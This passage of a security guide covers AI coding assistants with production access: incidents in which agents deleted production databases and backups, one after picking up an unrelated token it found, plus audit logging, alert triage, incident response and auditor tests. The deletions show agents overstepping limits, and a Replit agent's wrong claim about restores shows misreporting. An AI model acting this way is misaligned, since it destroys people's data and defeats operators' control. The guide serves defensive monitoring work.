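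Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, lost the site's production database in February 2026 while moving another website to the same cloud account. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to configuration files. Claude Code ran Terraform's command to delete everything in its records, which included the course site. This also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data about a day later.

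In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported a similar loss. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but the token could also delete storage. Railway later recovered the data.

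| Control | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Second approval for releases | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived deployment credentials | No effect | Little effect, because the programmer was signed in | Would have helped if they had replaced the token in the file |
| Separate production account | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, if no production token was within reach |
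| Backups under a separate login | Would have allowed recovery | Would have allowed recovery without Amazon's help | Would have allowed recovery without Railway's help |

These judgements assume that the assistant had no other way into production. In the PocketOS case, one forgotten token was enough to make that assumption false, because it gave the assistant access that nobody had meant it to have. A company that separates its accounts should also search repositories and laptops for old production keys.

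Many cloud services can also block the deletion of a database until someone turns off its deletion protection, or keep deleted data for a few days. Deletion protection helps prevent accidents, but an assistant with full administrative rights could turn it off during a task. Only an account that the assistant cannot access should be able to change the setting.

Backups need the same separation. For the billing service, a job could copy the database every night to a different cloud account, using a login that can add backups but can't change or delete old ones. The storage can also be set to block all deletions for 30 days. If someone deletes the database just before the next copy, the company loses almost a day of payment records, so the service probably also needs a continuous record of changes.

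Teams should restore a backup to an empty test database every few months, count the records and time the restore. They shouldn't rely on an assistant to tell them whether a restore will work, since Replit's agent got that wrong.

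## Auditing what add-ons do in production and responding to a compromise

To investigate deleted data, a company needs records, made at the time, that show which add-on deleted it, whose credential the add-on used and what else the add-on did. Restoring a backup brings back the data but doesn't provide this information.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose the billing programmer asks why card payments failed overnight, and the assistant queries the restricted view of failed payments through a database connector. A complete record of that call could look like this (the values are invented):

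```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T08:41:17Z",
  "person": "billing.programmer@example.com",
  "assistant": "Claude Code 2.1.290",
  "session": "session-48213",
  "add_on": "billing-db connector",
  "add_on_version": "1.4.2",
  "add_on_hash": "sha256:9c1f... (shortened)",
  "identity_used": "billing_assistant",
  "system": "billing database, read-only replica",
  "action": "SELECT on assistant.failed_payments",
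  "approval": "automatic, rule billing-read-3",
  "result": "allowed, 214 rows returned"
}
```

The person and the identity are separate fields because the programmer asked the question, but the query ran under a database account called `billing_assistant`. If version 1.4.2 of the connector later turns out to be hostile, one search on the version and hash will find every call it made. The approval field shows whether a person clicked to approve the call or a saved rule allowed it. The row count makes a sudden large export visible without the log having to store the rows.

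The company should also record refused calls, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. A record that lacks one of these fields leaves a gap in accountability. CISA (2026), announcing joint guidance with five partner agencies, listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks of AI agents.

### What the main assistants export

All four assistants below can send records to a company's own log system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Many companies collect these records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores security logs and raises alerts. The table is based on Anthropic's *Monitoring*, OpenAI (2026), GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* and Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*.

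| Assistant | What it can export | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tool calls, approvals, connector connections, loaded plugins, registered hooks | Export is off until someone configures it, and it hides many add-on names by default |
| Codex | Prompts, approvals, tool results, connector use, network requests allowed or refused | Prompt text has its own setting |
| GitHub Copilot | The steps of a session, including model calls and tool use | Prompts, responses and tool arguments are left out by default |
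| Cursor | Model requests, plugin installations, hook runs | For sessions on a laptop, it lists no approval events, and individual tool calls appear only if the team exports their contents |

The most important setting for auditing Claude Code is `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Without it, calls to any user-configured connector appear in the logs as `mcp_tool`, so an auditor can't distinguish the approved error-log connector from one that somebody found online. The setting also records complete shell commands, which sometimes contain passwords.

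Even then, two fields of the ideal record are incomplete. Claude Code reports the source of each approval, but it uses the same value, `config`, for saved rules, company policy and the current permission mode. It also records the programmer's Claude account for each call, but not the account that the connector used in the database. If the programmer signs in with an API key, the record contains only a random installation number instead of the Claude account, unless an administrator adds a name.

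Administrators should set the telemetry destination centrally. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) says that a managed value always overrides the programmer's own. Claude Code also lets an administrator lock the destination, but a programmer can still turn off the export unless the administrator locks the exporter settings too.

Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* describes a separate audit log of administrative changes, including new connectors, sign-ins to connectors and edits to the allowlist. The log contains no prompts or agent output, and Cursor recommends using hooks to log what programmers' assistants do.

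### Why production needs its own records

If the formatter steals a saved key, the theft won't appear in the assistant's log because the assistant isn't involved. The log is also easy to tamper with because it starts on the programmer's laptop. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains how the company used Cursor's hooks to record its own programmers' sessions. It also notes that a programmer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and that on a Mac the log file's owner can edit it before it leaves the machine. Hooks that Elastic distributes through its Cursor account don't reach anyone who signs in with a personal account.

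A production database can show that `billing_assistant` read 214 rows, but not who asked for them. A gateway can record both the read and the person who requested it.

A company without a gateway has to match the two logs, which is much easier if they share an identifier. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* lists fields that record whether an AI agent acted, which session it belonged to and who started it. Commits from Copilot's cloud agent link to their session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Claude Code's optional tracing feature, still in beta, can attach an identifier to each request to a remote connector, and the connector can store that identifier.

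Both logs are useful in an investigation. OpenAI learns from its laptop security software that something suspicious happened, then reads the Codex log to find out what the user had asked for.

Matching the logs can also reveal a stolen password. Only the connector should use `billing_assistant`, so a query with no matching call from an assistant suggests that someone else has the password. But missing telemetry can cause the same mismatch, and Cursor warns that some local sessions may export only some of their records or none.

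### Choosing which events to review

Suppose a company has 200 programmers whose assistants each make 150 calls a day, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. Suppose also that 150 of the company's daily calls touch production, and that each alert takes five minutes to review.

| | All calls | Calls that touch production |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 200 × 150 = 30,000 | 150 |
| False alarms per day | 300 | 1.5 |
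| Time to review them | 25 hours | 7.5 minutes |

An estimate of 150 calls per programmer is realistic. Elastic recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in two months, or about 280 per machine per working day. One call usually produces two or three events in Elastic's data, so each machine made roughly 100 to 140 calls per working day.

Real attacks are rare, which makes the first column even worse. Suppose one hostile call touches production in a month of 20 working days, and the detector catches 90% of such calls. If the company checks every call, about one alert in 6,700 is real, and people will stop reading them. If it checks only production calls, about one in 34 is real, which is often enough for people to keep reading.

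The false-alarm rate may be higher for production calls, which are more varied than the file reads that make up most of an assistant's work. Checking only production would also miss a theft on a laptop until the thief used what they took. The company should also check a few events outside production that are rare, potentially serious and easy to compare with an expected value.

| Event | Where to find it | What to compare it with |
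|---|---|---|
| New connector | Claude Code's `mcp_server_connection`; Cursor's `mcp_server_config` | The list of approved connectors |
| Unusual export | Database, gateway and source-host logs | The amount that account normally reads |
| Permission change | Cursor's `mcp_allowlist_rule`; role and token changes in cloud and source-host logs | An approved request |
| Deleted records | Audit logs of the source host and cloud provider; laptops that stop reporting | Scheduled clean-up jobs |

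Alerting on new connectors is useful only if the company already has an allowlist. Elastic found more than 300 different connectors in use, 86% of them used by only one or two people. Without an allowlist, a reviewer would have to investigate nearly every one.

An export alert needs a baseline for each account. In Elastic's example, an assistant normally reads about four credential files a day on a given machine. Twenty such reads in an hour, outside the current project, would be worth investigating.

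Claude Code logs an event whenever a programmer switches permission modes with a keyboard shortcut. These switches are often routine, so the alert should cover only switches to the mode that skips approvals.

**Deleted records** would have exposed the attacker who spent a week in Nx's repositories. The attacker began deleting records of pipeline runs in bulk within two minutes of the theft. Hsu believes that monitoring for such deletions would have prevented the attack, and Nx now does it. Hsu also says that sending GitHub's audit log to a SIEM requires an enterprise plan, which most teams don't have. A small team could instead have someone check the log every morning for deletions and new workflow files.

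The company should still store the other 29,850 daily calls, because an investigator may need them later. Anthropic leaves detection to the customer, since Claude Code only exports the events.

OpenAI has an AI agent examine alerts from laptops and pass its analysis to the security team. This could help the team handle more alerts, but the agent reads prompts and tool results that an attacker may have written, so it should be able to rank and explain alerts but not close serious ones.

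### Keeping the records from becoming the next leak

The attacker who tampered with Cursor's marketplace used credentials left in stored agent traces. According to Cursor, fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, so even a few exposed credentials can be enough for an attack like this.

Redaction reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Before exporting conversation content, Cursor replaces recognisable keys, email addresses and US social security numbers with markers. According to its documentation, a credential can still get through if it is split across fields or stored under an unusual name. Not collecting the text at all is safest, so companies should keep collection of prompts, responses and file contents turned off unless an investigation requires it.

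Elastic says it logs commands, file paths and tool names but not file contents, prompts or responses. But its script also keeps the original data from each hook in a field called `raw`. Anyone copying the script should check what their version of Cursor includes in that data and remove anything they have promised not to collect.

Names and paths can be sensitive too. Anthropic notes that its Cowork assistant sends the paths of connected folders, and usually the user's email address, even when an administrator has switched off all content. A folder named after an unannounced acquisition could reveal the deal to everyone who can search the logs.

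**Retention** periods should differ by type of record. A year is reasonable for the fields in the billing example, because the hostile JetBrains extensions went undetected for more than seven months. Full traces need a much shorter limit, perhaps 30 days, which is Claude Code's default for the copies it keeps on a laptop. Claude Code pauses its clean-up if it can't read a settings file safely, so an administrator should set the period centrally and watch for the event that reports a skipped clean-up.

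Elastic hides these fields from its general security staff, so only the small team that runs the system can see them. Laptops need only a credential that can add records, so someone who steals it can't read or delete anything.

### What programmers may expect

An assistant's log shows when a programmer started work, which files they struggled with and how often they asked for help. Claude Code can also export active time and lines of code changed, and Anthropic suggests using lines changed as a measure of productivity. A company that promises to monitor only for security should leave both measurements off, as Anthropic's sample SIEM configuration does.

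Before its rollout, Elastic published an internal page stating what it would collect, who could search it and why. It reports that employees asked about unusual cases but did not object to the idea itself. This is the company's own account, and some employees may not have felt free to object, but telling people first is clearly better than letting them discover the collection themselves.

Programmers can also fairly expect that:

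- a reviewer opens one person's records only for a stated reason, and the system logs that search;
- managers don't use the records in performance reviews;
- the company deletes them on the promised date.

In some countries, employers must also consult staff or their representatives before monitoring them, so the company should get legal advice before it turns on the export.

### Responding to a compromised add-on

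Suppose the inventory shows that the billing programmer's laptop installed the tampered Claude Code extension. Uninstalling it would leave much of the attack in place. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login. It also installed separate scripts, which would keep running without the extension. These scripts started with the computer and retried their connection about once a minute.

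The company should respond in this order:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. Stop any remote workspace or scheduled task that uses the same accounts.
2. **Revoke credentials from a clean machine.** Malware could copy a new password typed on the infected laptop. Start with credentials that can publish software or change production, then cancel browser sessions, OAuth grants and the remaining keys. Check that each old credential no longer works.
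3. **Look for persistence.** Search the laptop for new login keys and start-up programs. Search the accounts for new access keys, mail-forwarding rules, authorised applications and workflow files. If the assistant followed a hidden instruction, also check the instruction files, hooks and settings it could have changed.
4. **Check what the credentials were used for.** Use the logs of the services that accepted them, from the first possible theft until the moment each credential stopped working.
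5. **Rebuild the laptop.** Reinstall the operating system, get the code from the source host and install add-ons from the approved list. Don't restore the old extension folders or let the editor's synchronisation feature bring them back.
6. **Notify the people affected.** Name the credentials they have to replace and the period in which someone could have used them.

Cursor's instructions are to remove the attacker's files before replacing credentials. Revoking the credentials first is safer, because stolen copies work from any computer, even after the laptop is cleaned. Nx cut off the affected contributor's access 82 minutes after it noticed the hostile release, but took about six hours to begin replacing tokens across its repositories. An attacker could have done a lot of damage in that time. If two people are available, one can isolate the machine while the other revokes the credentials.

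When responders look for ways an attacker has kept access, they have to check repositories too. Less than a minute after the Nx contributor installed the poisoned library, the attacker used the name of a trusted bot to push a workflow designed to collect the organisation's secrets. Reinstalling the operating system on the contributor's laptop would not have removed that workflow.

The fourth step should cover all activity, even if it doesn't resemble the original attack. In Hsu's timeline, use of the stolen GitHub token stopped, then resumed four days later from different software, possibly because the thief had sold the token. A search for only the first program would have missed the later activity.

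Cursor supplied a quick check that looked for the attacker's login key and reported a machine without it as "not impacted". The check would miss a machine where the extension installed its other scripts but failed to write the key, or where someone had already removed the key. A company should rely on its record of which machines installed a tampered version, and use the check only to find further cases.

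Cursor also published scripts that remove the extension, the key and the start-up programs, and report an error if any of them remain. The scripts can remove only what investigators had found when they were published. Cursor tells users to assess whether they need to rebuild, and Hsu advises Nx Console's users to consider it. Rebuilding is the better default for a programmer's laptop with access to production, because it takes perhaps a day and doesn't depend on investigators having found everything.

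Anyone who has to revoke a credential needs to be notified immediately, even though notification comes last in the list. Cursor handled this well. It emailed team administrators to tell them which keys to replace, and asked the issuing services to revoke those keys. Laws and contracts may also set deadlines for reporting a breach, so someone should check them on the first day.

### Tests for an auditor

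Elastic's deployment tool reported success on every machine while no records arrived, because Cursor loads its hooks only when it starts and nobody had restarted it. An auditor therefore needs to cause an event and follow it to the person who should respond. These four tests take about a day, apart from the wait in the third:

1. **Plant a credential.** Repeat the sandbox test with a working cloud key that has no permissions, and check that the blocked read leaves a record. Then try the key from another computer. The cloud provider should refuse it, and the attempt should raise an alert.
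2. **Try a harmless forbidden action.** Ask the assistant to read an empty test table that `billing_assistant` has no permission to open. The database should refuse. Find the attempt in both the assistant's log and the database's, and check that they lead to the same person and session.
3. **Stop the records.** Turn off the export on a test laptop and keep using the assistant. Someone should notice within a working day.
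4. **Trace a real change.** Pick a production change from last month that involved an assistant. Ask the security team to identify the person, the add-on and its version, the credential and the approval within an hour.

The auditor should tell one senior manager about the tests in advance, but not the people who review alerts. In the first test, the auditor should measure how long the alert takes to reach a person and how long that person then takes to disable the key. If the night reviewer has to wait until morning for someone with permission to revoke the key, the company should give the night reviewer that permission.
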